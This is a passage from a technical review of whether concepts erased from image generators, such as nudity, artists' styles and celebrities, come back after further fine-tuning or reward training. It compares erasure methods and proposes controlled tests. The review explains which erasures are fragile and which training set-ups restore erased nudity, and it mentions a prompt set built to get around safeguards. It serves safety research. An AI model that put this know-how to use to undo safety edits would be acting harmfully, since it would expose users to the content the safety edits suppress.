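This makes the scaling of each component important. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, prompt adherence $P$ is the raw CLIP score, about 0.29 for most methods, which alone caps SPQR at about 0.62. For v2.1, the benchmark divides the CLIP score by a ceiling taken from Stable Diffusion 3, which puts $P$ near 0.98. UCE's SPQR is 0.602 on v1.5 and 0.945 on v2.1, and almost all of the difference comes from this change of scale. Quality $Q$ depends on the best and worst FID among the methods compared, so adding a method with a very bad FID would raise the scores of the others.

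Changing how the combined score is calculated affects the rankings less than the scores themselves. Alam and colleagues replaced $\Delta_h$ with $\Delta_h/\tau$, tried values of $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5, and varied the scaling and the weights. The rank correlation with the default order never fell below 0.964. They advise reading the combined score alongside its four parts.

Drift has two further limits as a measure of relearning. It counts every kind of harmful image, so a rise may not come from the erased concept. It also has no control showing how the same training affects the original model. Training can make harmful images more common even in a model with no concepts erased, as happened on a small scale when Diffusion-DPO trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on human votes.

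### Relearning curves

A relearning curve plots the concept rate or the erasure rate at intervals during training, so it shows how quickly a concept returns, which a before-and-after comparison does not. *Robust Concept Erasure* gives these curves for the deliberate restoration of Van Gogh's style described earlier. CeFlune, the paper's own erasure method, starts with an erasure rate of 99%, drops to 6.5% by step 50 and reaches zero by step 100. AdvUnlearn starts lower, at 92%, but still has 72.5% at step 100. A test at step 0 alone would have ranked CeFlune higher, even though AdvUnlearn kept far more of its erasure during this training.

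The fraction $F$ allows fairer comparisons between methods that start with different erasure rates. The original model showed Van Gogh's style in every image, which is an erasure rate of 0%. Measured against that, training had undone 93% of CeFlune's erasure by step 50 and only 21% of AdvUnlearn's by step 100. Before training, UCE's erasure rate was 43.5% and ESD's was 90%. If both fell to 18.5%, training would have undone 57% of UCE's erasure and 79% of ESD's.

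These curves show how fast a model learns or recovers a style from pictures of it. To tell learning from recovery, a researcher could add a curve for a style the model never knew, taught with the same number of pictures. If the model picked up the erased style much faster, some knowledge of that style probably survived the erasure.

Steps are a poor unit for comparing supervised fine-tuning with reward training. In the DDPO experiments, four gradient steps used 256 generated images, so 100 steps would use 6,400 scored images. For reward training, plotting the concept rate against the reward is more useful, because a developer needs to know how much of the concept returns for a given gain in quality.

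### A controlled test for reward training

A sound test would give the erased model and the original model the same reward training, with the same reward model, training prompts, number of scored images and KL weight. Each run should use its own starting weights as the reference model, so that the KL penalty doesn't itself pull the erased model back towards the concept.

A third run could start from the erased model and shuffle the scores among the images in each group. Training would still change the weights, but not toward better images. If the concept returned just as often in this run, the cause would be further training in general rather than training for quality.

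At regular checkpoints, each model would generate images from the same evaluation prompts and starting noise, with the same sampler and guidance weight. Because the noise is fixed, researchers can compare images one by one and count how many gained the concept and how many lost it. They should also repeat each training run with different random seeds, because ten thousand images from one run give a precise concept rate for that run but don't show whether another run would reach a similar rate.

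Some evaluation prompts should name the concept, some should imply it and some should avoid it. For Van Gogh, these might be "a painting by Van Gogh", "a swirling night sky in thick oil paint" and "a photograph of a bus". For nudity, "a life-drawing class" would imply the concept. Most of the evaluation prompts should not appear in the training set.

Results for different prompts can suggest which mechanism restored a concept. Suppose no training prompt named Van Gogh, and his style returned only when an evaluation prompt named him. Amplification acts on training prompts, so it couldn't explain this directly, and weights shared between prompts would be the likelier cause. If nudity appears in images generated from prompts that avoid it, the reward model probably favours nudity.

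The test should also track neighbouring concepts. *Robust Concept Erasure* reports that erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD raised the share of images that failed to show the requested style from 6.2% to 37.0% for five other artists, including Monet and Munch. If reward training restored all six styles at once, it would probably be repairing damage from the erasure.

### Reading the original-model control

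The original model shows how much of a rise to expect without any relearning. If training makes every picture clearer, the detector will recognise Van Gogh's style more often in both models. As a first approximation, a general gain in realism or prompt-following multiplies both rates by the same factor. If the original's rate goes from $q_O$ to $q_O'$, the expected rate in the erased model is

$$q_{\text{expected}}=q_E\,\frac{q_O'}{q_O}$$

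Anything well above this suggests that training has weakened the erasure. All the numbers in the next table are invented.

| Invented case | Original model, before and after | Erased model, before and after | Expected from a general gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prompts name the concept | 60% → 75% | 2% → 2.5% | 2.5% |
| B: prompts name the concept | 60% → 75% | 2% → 17% | 2.5% |
| C: prompts name the concept | 75% → 99.8% | 1% → 60% | 1.3% |
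| D: prompts avoid the concept | 1% → 4% | 1% → 4% | 4% |

In case A, the general gain explains the whole rise. In case B, the erased model shows the concept more than eight times as often as before, while the original model's rate grew by only a quarter. Both rates rose by 15 points, so subtracting one gain from the other would wrongly suggest that the erasure was unaffected.

Case C follows the earlier amplification example, in which the odds increase by a factor of 148 in both models. A researcher who compared changes in odds, as many statistical tests do, would find no difference between the models and might miss that the erasure had clearly failed. Comparing the rates themselves avoids this error.

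In case D, the control doesn't show whether the reward favours the concept in any model or the detector is raising more false alarms. People would have to look at the images to find out. The equal change in the original model helps to explain the rise, but if the concept is really there, the erased model is again drawing what it was meant not to draw.

Small samples would make some of these cases hard to tell apart. A rate of 2% in 200 images is four images, and the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. A sample of that size is enough to recognise case B or C, but distinguishing a rise to 2.5% from a rise to 4% would take thousands of images per checkpoint.

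## Erased concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

The evidence that harmless training can bring back an erased concept comes from supervised fine-tuning experiments, none of which used a reward model. Several groups have erased a concept from an image generator, trained the model on pictures that don't show the concept, and tested the model again.

### How much returns

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who first posted their work in October 2024, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They erased 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) or four kinds of unsafe content. They then trained each erased model for 1,000 steps on similar images: ten other celebrities, nine other characters, other things such as trout and roses, or pictures from prompts that had produced nothing inappropriate in ten attempts. They trained all the weights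 for UCE and a LoRA for the other methods.

The table shows how often each model produced the erased content before and after this training. SDD is closely related to ESD. SalUn and SHS change only the weights that matter most for the concept.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
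| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | no usable model |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

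Some of these rows are weak evidence about relearning. SalUn had barely erased the objects or the unsafe content before fine-tuning. The Iron Man rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so a rise from 0 to 10% probably means three images. The unsafe rates depend on Q16, the unreliable classifier, and most of them were high before fine-tuning. ESD on Stable Diffusion v2.1 is a clearer case, because its unsafe share rose from 15.5% to 78.0%.

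Erased objects also appeared occasionally in response to prompts that didn't ask for them. After the extra training, a model told to draw an airplane might draw a car instead. Suriyakumar and colleagues counted such cases across 2,000 prompts. The highest rate was 0.8%, for SDD, and there were no cases for EraseDiff, SHS or SalUn.

A comparison with the original model in *Safety Alignment Backfires* shows that nudity increased because fine-tuning weakened the erasure. The researchers fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 and versions with nudity erased on three sets of cartoon images. The share of generated images with exposed body parts fell from 56.5% to an average of 50.8% in the original model. In the ESD model, it rose from 11.5% to 27.4% when both the erasure and the fine-tuning changed all the weights. If it had fallen by the same proportion as in the original model, it would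 have ended at about 10.3%.

Nudity also returned early in training on Pokémon drawings. In images saved every 200 steps, it reappeared before the model had learned the drawing style. The researchers suggest that the weights first move back towards those of the original model, as they appeared to in Kodama and colleagues' small networks, before adapting to the new pictures. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, Suriyakumar and colleagues brought some of them back with only 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 images.

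The same kind of training increased the share of FLUX.1 dev's portraits that had signatures from 3% to 25%, although the Pokémon drawings had none. But the researchers had not erased anything from that model, and Black Forest Labs has not said whether it suppressed signatures. The model may simply have moved towards illustration, where signatures are common.

### Styles, objects, celebrities and nudity

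The four tasks above don't allow a fair comparison between kinds of concept, because one involved 100 people and another a single character. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4, using much the same procedure for each.

For each erased concept, GPT-4o, a language model, listed ten related concepts. For a golf ball, these ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. For Van Gogh's style, they included Impressionism, Cubism and Surrealism. Stable Diffusion 3 generated 50 images of each related concept, and a classifier removed any that showed the erased one. The erased model was then fine-tuned on the ten concepts one after another, for eight epochs each.

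The table gives the share of test images in which a classifier detected the erased concept, before and after all ten rounds. The figure in brackets is the fraction of the erasure that training undid, calculated from the published rates. Receler is the method that trains against adversarial prompts.

| Concept (rate in original model) | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball (98%) | 0% → 54% (0.55) | 1% → 11% (0.10) | 0% → 15% (0.15) | 0% → 4% (0.04) |
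| Dog (100%) | 18% → 100% (1.00) | 0% → 5% (0.05) | 28% → 49% (0.29) | 0% → 22% (0.22) |
| Pikachu (100%) | 0% → 39% (0.39) | 0% → 2% (0.02) | 3% → 24% (0.22) | not tested |
| Van Gogh's style (98%) | 8% → 44% (0.40) | 31% → 53% (0.33) | not tested | 0% → 13% (0.13) |
| Brad Pitt (68%) | 3% → 54% (0.78) | 4% → 24% (0.31) | 4% → 33% (0.45) | not tested |
| Angelina Jolie (92%) | 8% → 52% (0.52) | 34% → 36% (0.03) | 28% → 32% (0.06) | not tested |
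| Lionel Messi (71%) | 8% → 55% (0.75) | 24% → 36% (0.26) | 28% → 38% (0.23) | not tested |
| Nudity (95%) | 24% → 73% (0.69) | not tested | 16% → 70% (0.68) | 0% → 61% (0.64) |

With about 100 images per test, a rate can easily be off by ten percentage points, so the differences between the three celebrities mean little. The erasure method mattered more than whether the concept was an object, a style or a celebrity. ESD lost between two-fifths and all of its erasure, while UCE never lost more than a third.

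After training, MACE and Receler kept most of their erasure of golf balls and dogs but lost about two-thirds of their erasure of nudity. One likely reason is that people who want a picture of a dog usually use the word "dog", whereas a model can draw nudity without any explicit word in the prompt. Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly point out that editing the cross-attention layers works best when the concept is tied to particular words, such as a celebrity's name.

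Despite these figures, *The Illusion of Unlearning* classes MACE and Receler as having resisted the return of nudity. It counts a concept as having returned only if the classifier finds it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. MACE's images showed nudity 70% of the time, but they did not meet the second condition because they matched their prompts poorly, with a CLIP score of 0.23 compared with 0.32 for the original.

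Styles also returned after erasure with other methods. With SalUn, the share of images in which the classifier found Van Gogh's style rose from 15% to 70% after the extra training, and Picasso's rose from 23% to 56%. With EraseDiff, Van Gogh's rose from 13% to 60% and Picasso's from 19% to 53%. Concept Ablation did not remove Van Gogh's style, which the classifier found in 96% of images before the extra training and 94% after it.

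### How close the training images are

George and colleagues report that erased concepts return even after training on general or unrelated prompts. When they fine-tuned on a sequence of related concepts, golf balls erased by ESD reached 34% after four concepts, 53% after seven and 54% after ten.

This sequence can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of more training, because both change at each stage. The paper is also inconsistent about the order, describing it once as starting with the most similar concept and once with the least similar. A second experiment separated the two effects by training a fresh copy of the erased model on each concept alone and counting the epochs, up to 91, until the CLIP score recovered.

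The three cartoon sets in *Safety Alignment Backfires* differ in how close they are to nudity. The Pokémon set has no people, the Naruto set has people, and the set from the illustration site Danbooru has people in sometimes suggestive pictures but no nudity. Training on any of the three restored some nudity in the ESD model with all weights trained, and the sets closer to nudity restored more. The model showed exposed body parts in 17.8% of images after training on the Pokémon set, 24.3% after Naruto and 40.0% after Danbooru.

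How much erased content returns depends on the captions as well as the pictures. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned erased models on about 5,000 everyday photographs with English captions, and then on photographs from the same collection with Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi captions. Their robustness score is higher when less harmful content returns, but it can't be converted into a harm rate. For ESD on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the score was 0.684 with English captions and averaged 0.291 with the other languages. UCE's score fell from 0.942 to 0.571, but MACE's rose from 0.657 to 0.756. With art images, which are closest to what a developer might use to make a model's images look better, ESD scored 0.606 and UCE 0.742.

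Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried to show mathematically why closeness should matter. Their model is so simple that its noise prediction is just a matrix times the noisy image, $Wx_t$. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the directions that belong to the erased concept and $\mathcal{S}$ the directions that the fine-tuning gradients cover. After a perfect erasure, the matrix produces nothing in $\mathcal{C}$. They derive a lower limit on how hard training then pushes on those directions:

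$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of the gradient in $\mathcal{C}$, and $\gamma$ is supposed to measure how much $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ overlap. From this they conclude that if there is any overlap, the erased concept will inevitably return to some degree.

The formula does not support that conclusion. They define $\gamma$ as the smallest eigenvalue of $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$, which is zero unless both $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ fill the entire space. In any realistic case, the limit therefore says only that the gradient's size is at least zero. Calculating the gradient at the start of fine-tuning directly gives

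$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

and this expression doesn't contain the fine-tuning images at all. In the linear model, every training set initially pushes equally hard on the erased directions, so the model can't explain why Danbooru pictures restore more nudity than Pokémon drawings. The case for closeness rests on the experiments.

### Erasures that held

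UCE was the best at keeping concepts erased in several of these experiments. After it had erased 100 celebrities, training all the weights or only the cross-attention weights never raised their recognition above 0.4%, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found no sign of return after training a LoRA. MACE also kept objects erased, and their rate fell from 4.5% to 3.3% after fine-tuning. In Stable Diffusion v2.1, fine-tuning did not bring back Iron Man after ESD had erased the character.

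Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for the choices that explain these differences:

- The formula-based edit in UCE held better than the methods that erase by gradient training, and MACE, which combines the two, came in between.
- Erasing more concepts at once made ESD more fragile but had no clear effect on the other six methods.
- Letting ESD change all the weights, rather than only the cross-attention weights, reduced the return only slightly.

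They suggest that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps the erased name directly to a more general concept, such as "a celebrity", which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Liu and Zhang were still able to bring back objects erased by UCE using a few pictures of them. Training on other subjects may not bring back an erased concept because the embeddings of their prompts overlap too little with that of the erased name.

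UCE was less effective at erasing concepts that aren't tied to a name. It left Van Gogh's style in 31% of images before any further training and hardly reduced the unsafe content in the first table, so that training had less erasure to undo.

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of edits on Stable Diffusion v1.4, its larger successor SDXL and FLUX.1 Schnell. They used UCE to remove unsafe content and to balance the genders shown for professions. They used another method, ReFACT, to change what a word depicts, for example making "lime" produce a lemon. They then fine-tuned the models on Naruto images or, with DreamBooth, on a few pictures of a single object or pet. They conclude that edits generally don't survive fine-tuning, though UCE's survive better than ReFACT's.

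Part of UCE's advantage may come from the set-up. The runs with LoRA and DoRA (a LoRA variant with more freedom to change the weights) trained only the text encoder, which ReFACT edits. They froze the image network, which UCE edits. UCE and ReFACT also made different kinds of edit, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

The gender results are milder than the general conclusion. He and colleagues report a gender share for each of six professions, where 0.5 means balance. The average was 0.77 in the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.55 after UCE. Fine-tuning moved it to between 0.49 and 0.61, still close to balance, although individual professions varied more than before. The average change per profession was 0.115 after full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, and 0.057 after DreamBooth. If each share comes from 30 independent images, chance alone would produce an average change of about 0.10.

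The difference between ESD and UCE persists in newer generators. Alam and colleagues report these robustness scores after full fine-tuning on everyday photographs:

| Generator | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.684 | 0.942 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 0.688 | 0.937 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.603 | 0.861 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.559 | 0.850 |
| FLUX | 0.682 | 0.910 |

On v1.5, RECE, which builds on UCE, was the most robust of the eleven methods, at 0.980. Forget-Me-Not (0.149) and AdvUnlearn (0.159) were the least robust. AdvUnlearn's low score is surprising because it held up best when *Robust Concept Erasure* deliberately restored Van Gogh's style. But that test was much shorter, and this one counted all kinds of harmful images. Resistance to one kind of later training evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

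Seven of the eleven methods scored above 0.5 in this test, which by the printed formula would mean that their images became safer. This is hard to reconcile with the general collapse of safety that Alam and colleagues describe. The ranking also depends on the test prompts. With Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get around safeguards, ESD's score fell from 0.684 to 0.020 and UCE's from 0.942 to 0.384, while RECE still scored 0.727.

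### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune generators with LoRA because it takes less compute than training all the weights. Alam and colleagues conclude that, for most robust methods, it also undoes less of the erasure. On v1.5, ESD scored 0.684 after full fine-tuning and 0.950 after LoRA, while STEREO scored 0.383 and 0.923. Overall, LoRA gave a higher score for six methods, a lower one for four and the same one for RECE.

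*Safety Alignment Backfires* appears to find the opposite. In its main comparison, the researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ESD, then trained on Pokémon drawings. They varied whether each stage changed all the weights or only a LoRA:

| Erasure, then later training | Images classed as unsafe | Images with exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, then all weights | 9.2% → 13.6% | 1.8% → 2.9% |
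| All weights, then LoRA | 9.2% → 8.9% | 1.8% → 2.3% |
| LoRA, then LoRA | 3.9% → 20.0% | 0.7% → 5.8% |

The original model's rates were 73.6% and 33.4%, so even the worst combination undid only about a fifth of the erasure.

The two papers' results agree where their set-ups match. Alam and colleagues added a LoRA to models whose own weights had been changed by the erasure. The middle row uses the same arrangement and shows almost no loss. The large loss occurs only when the erasure itself is a LoRA.

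In the Pokémon experiment, the researchers think the second LoRA learns to cancel the first. To check this, they subtracted the second LoRA from the original model, which then drew less nudity, even when prompted for it. The second LoRA had therefore learned to add nudity, although none of its training pictures showed any. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't prove that the nudity returned because the erasure was stored as a LoRA, because the erasing LoRA also differed in other ways from the erasure that trained all the weights. Its learning rate was ten times as high, and it initially removed more nudity.

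Results from a wider set of prompts in the same paper weaken the evidence against LoRA. Averaged over the three cartoon sets, nudity after ESD rose from 4.5% to 17.1% when both erasure and fine-tuning used LoRA, and from 11.5% to 27.4% when both changed all the weights. After SDD, nudity rose more with LoRA, from 3.7% to 29.1%, than with all weights, from 4.3% to 24.8%. For Van Gogh's style, the average CLIP similarity recovered less with LoRA, from 0.171 to 0.199, than with all weights, from 0.173 to 0.224. The original model scored 0.313.

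The amount of training differs too. Alam and colleagues trained for 10 to 20 epochs with full fine-tuning and 1 to 3 with LoRA. With 5,000 images in batches of 16, that is roughly 3,100 to 6,300 steps for full fine-tuning and 300 to 900 for LoRA. They list a learning rate of 0.0001 for both. In the cartoon experiments, both kinds of training ran for 5,000 steps, and full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00001. The researchers who ran those experiments found that a higher learning rate brought nudity back sooner. Full fine-tuning would therefore look harsher under the benchmark's settings and milder under the cartoon settings.

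Fine-tuning with LoRA can bring back erased concepts. Suriyakumar and colleagues used it in the test that brought back almost all the celebrities erased by ESD. Erasure was also less robust at a higher LoRA rank. When Alam and colleagues raised the rank from 4 to 16 on v1.5, ESD's robustness score fell from 0.981 to 0.867 and UCE's from 0.923 to 0.671.

UCE is also one of the methods that did worse with LoRA (0.819) than with full fine-tuning (0.942), and it did worse still (0.786) when training changed only the cross-attention weights. UCE edits those weights, and LoRA in this benchmark trains only attention layers. Concentrating training in the attention layers may disturb the edit more than spreading it over the whole network.

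### From supervised fine-tuning to reward training

Some of these findings should also apply to reward training, because they concern the weights rather than the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning and reward training can both use LoRA, and both change weights that affect the output for many prompts. If an ESD model loses its erasure after a few hundred steps of training on drawings, its suppression of the concept is fragile whatever loss the next developer uses.

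The direction of the change is harder to predict. Supervised fine-tuning uses pictures from outside the erased model, such as photographs, drawings or the output of another generator. It also uses the loss that trained the original model, so undoing whatever the erasure did to predictions on ordinary images can lower the loss. Reward training uses the erased model's own pictures, so it lacks this pull towards the original model. A KL penalty can also keep the model close to its erased state on the training prompts.

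On the other hand, the researchers in these experiments chose or filtered their training pictures to exclude the erased concept. Supervised fine-tuning on such pictures lacks the amplification that can occur in reward training. The rates in the tables above are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rates that reward training would produce.

In the DDPO experiments, a run of 20,000 scored images took about 310 gradient steps. That is fewer than the 1,000 to 5,000 steps in most of the experiments in this section, but many more than the 20 that brought back celebrities erased with MACE. A step on a reward and a step on the denoising loss can change the weights by very different amounts, so the number of steps doesn't show whether a DDPO run of that length would bring back an erased concept.

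## What is known about reward training after erasure

No published experiment appears to have taken an image generator with an erased concept, trained it for image quality with DDPO, GRPO (the group-based method that Flow-GRPO adapts), Diffusion-DPO or reward backpropagation, and checked whether the concept returned. The closest evidence comes from work that uses reward training to remove a concept, and from studies of how much other models forget during reinforcement learning.

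A few projects had most of the pieces. Vysotskyi and colleagues, who erased concepts with a detector-based reward, also used the LAION aesthetic predictor to compare their training method with DDPO. But both aesthetic runs started from the ordinary Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the comparison concerned the aesthetic score. *FlowErase-RL* trained for erasure and quality at the same time. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) writes its reward as

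$$R=\lambda_{\text{erase}}\,r_{\text{erase}}+\lambda_{\text{quality}}\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

The quality term stops the model from satisfying the erasure term with blank or distorted pictures. Because the erasure term stays active throughout training, the experiment can't show what happens when a later developer trains for quality alone. *ForceForget* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to erase. Friedrich and colleagues trained models further on only safe images, but they used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

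### A preference model with a safety direction

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, come closest to training for quality while also recording unsafe content. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, with no concepts erased, using GRPO and a reward built from HPSv2.

The program first uses HPSv2 to embed a few safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and a few phrases describing sexual content. Subtracting the average unsafe embedding from the average safe one, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a safety direction $v$. If a training prompt's embedding $z_T$ points away from $v$, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and compares the image's embedding $z_I$ with a shifted target:

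$$r=\frac{z_I\cdot(z_T+\alpha v)}{\lVert z_T+\alpha v\rVert}$$

The generator still receives the original prompt. All images in a group share the denominator, so group normalisation cancels it. At the paper's setting of $\alpha=0.5$, an image's advantage therefore depends on $z_I\cdot z_T+0.5\,z_I\cdot v$. The first term rewards matching the prompt, including any nudity it describes, and the second rewards looking safe. For prompts that lean safe, only the first term applies, which is essentially the HPSv2 score. The pseudocode instead adds the safety direction to every prompt.

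The main version trained on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 ordinary prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. Another version, which Kumar and colleagues call "unsafe anchor", penalised unsafe content without using safe phrases as targets. The table gives results on the 4,703 prompts also used to test ESD.

| Model | Inappropriate images | Exposed body parts detected | Breasts, genitals and buttocks only |
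|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 48.9% | 646 | 304 |
| Main version | 18.07% | 31 | 4 |
| Unsafe-anchor version | 33.43% | 15 | 3 |

The paper's abstract reports 18.07% and 15 detections together, but Kumar and colleagues' project page shows that they come from different models. Feet, bellies and armpits account for almost all of the difference between 31 and 15 detections. The models differ more on other kinds of content. The main version reduced violence from 46.3% to 17.3% of images and hate from 44.2% to 16.0%, although its unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity. The unsafe-anchor version left harassment and illegal activity slightly above their original levels. These percentages come from Q16, a classifier that Alam and colleagues replaced because they considered it unreliable.

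Training also raised the main version's GenEval score from 42.08% to 47.83%. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement. A version trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.12%. RECE lowered the score to 38.36%.

### Checkpoints and reward variants

Kumar and colleagues tracked the HPSv2 score of several versions during training and measured each one's GenEval score, nudity rate and inappropriate-content rate at checkpoints. The best balance, a GenEval score of 48.8% and a nudity rate of 0.5%, came from training on more than 30,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm. Training on nudity prompts alone levelled off quickly.

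Three other versions kept the same mix of nudity and ordinary prompts and changed only the phrases that define the safety direction. One used a full stop instead of a safe phrase, another used phrases specific to nudity, and the third used a wide range of safe descriptions written with ChatGPT. The third version's GenEval score fell to 10.8%, so a preference-based reward with a safety direction can also ruin a model. In a more successful run, sample images from one nudity prompt were still explicit at step 50 but conservative by step 200, and NudeNet detected no nudity at step 600.

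A separate comparison changed the reward. SafeCLIP here means rewarding images that match ordinary prompts and penalizing images that match nudity prompts. The unsafe score comes from running NudeNet on images generated from nudity prompts, and lower is better.

| Reward | Ordinary prompts | Unsafe score | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | none | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
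| SafeCLIP | 2,000 | 0.700 | 28.41 | 91.84 |
| SafeCLIP | 7,000 | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| SafeCLIP | 100,000 | 0.816 | 28.23 | 93.27 |
| SafeCLIP plus a penalty from a vision-language model | 7,000 | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| Penalty for matching nudity prompts only | none | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Safety direction | 7,000 | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The penalty-only model avoided nudity by producing structureless images that matched no prompt. With 100,000 ordinary prompts, nudity prompts made up only about 2% of the mix, which may be why the unsafe score hardly fell. This dilution can't explain the whole pattern, because training with 2,000 ordinary prompts also worked less well than training with 7,000.

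None of the main versions rewards quality alone. Two comparisons come close, but the paper describes both unclearly. An appendix calls the SafeCLIP run with 100,000 prompts "positive-only", which would mean that it rewarded only a match with ordinary prompts, but the main comparison also lists 1,900 nudity prompts. In the other comparison, Kumar and colleagues removed the safety direction, presumably leaving the plain HPSv2 match as the only reward. If so, training for preference did not remove nudity from a model that already drew it, since the unsafe score stayed above 0.6 throughout. This is weak evidence about whether the same training would bring nudity back to a model that had stopped drawing it, because the unsafe score started too close to its maximum to rise.

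The KL penalty in these experiments also gives little guidance. Kumar and colleagues report that the divergence stayed below 0.05, but they calculate it from the ratio between the current model's step probabilities and those of the model that generated the batch. A low value therefore shows that each update was small, but the model could still have moved far over roughly 300,000 updates. On everyday captions, FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, which means the model's output had moved further from real photographs than it did with ESD (40.73) or UCE (37.41). The CLIP score barely changed. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise in FID to training on the model's own synthetic pictures.

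### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Suppression is a learned behaviour, so training that causes less forgetting might also preserve an erasure better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested abilities the models already had, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot.

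Because more training usually means more forgetting, the study compared the best trade-offs between new skill and old-task performance that each method achieved across dozens of models trained with different settings. With reinforcement learning, performance on the old tasks stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill on the new task only with much larger drops in performance on the old ones, most sharply in mathematics.

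To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that classified both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to say whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different models could solve the task perfectly. How much the network forgot about clothing depended closely on

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid c))\big]$$

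where $\pi_0$ is the model before further training, $\pi$ the model afterwards, and $c$ an input from the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends on the training data rather than the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible. On the science questions, fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers gave results much like GRPO, while training it on fixed sets of good and bad answers gave results like supervised fine-tuning. Training a model on its own output keeps it close to its existing behavior, whereas training on outside data can move it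 far away.

Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful model closest to the starting one. For a single prompt, the closest such model keeps the images that pass, in their old proportions, and drops the rest. Suppose an erased model shows the concept in 1% of images, and that 50% of those pass compared with 25% of the others. The closest successful model then shows it in

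$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.25}\approx 2\%$$

of images. If only images with the concept pass, the figure is 100%. The nearest solution can therefore be one that restores the concept.

The theorem also fits quality training poorly. No beauty score counts as a pass, so without a KL penalty, training keeps pushing the model towards the highest-scoring pictures. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why divergence on a new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds in more varied generative domains. None of their experiments used an image generator.

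### Replies and tests on other models

Later work also finds that reinforcement learning can preserve old behaviour better than supervised fine-tuning, but disagrees about why. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two methods in simulations with simple bell curves. Reinforcement learning preserved old behaviour better when the starting model had several peaks, which the paper considers more like a real language model. With a single peak, supervised fine-tuning could forget less, as one might expect, because it tries to cover every kind of output in its data while reinforcement learning concentrates on the outputs that do best.

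*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for a model that mixes one old behaviour with one new behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely disturbs the old behaviour if the two hardly overlap, but only because its target explicitly includes the old behaviour:

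$$p_\alpha=\alpha\,p_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{new}}$$

For an erased generator, "old" has to mean the suppressed response to the concept's name. The target lacks this component if the KL penalty compares the model with the original model rather than the erased one, or if the penalty is never computed on prompts that name the concept. The overlap may also be large, because painting in oils and painting like Van Gogh have much more in common than two well-separated peaks do.

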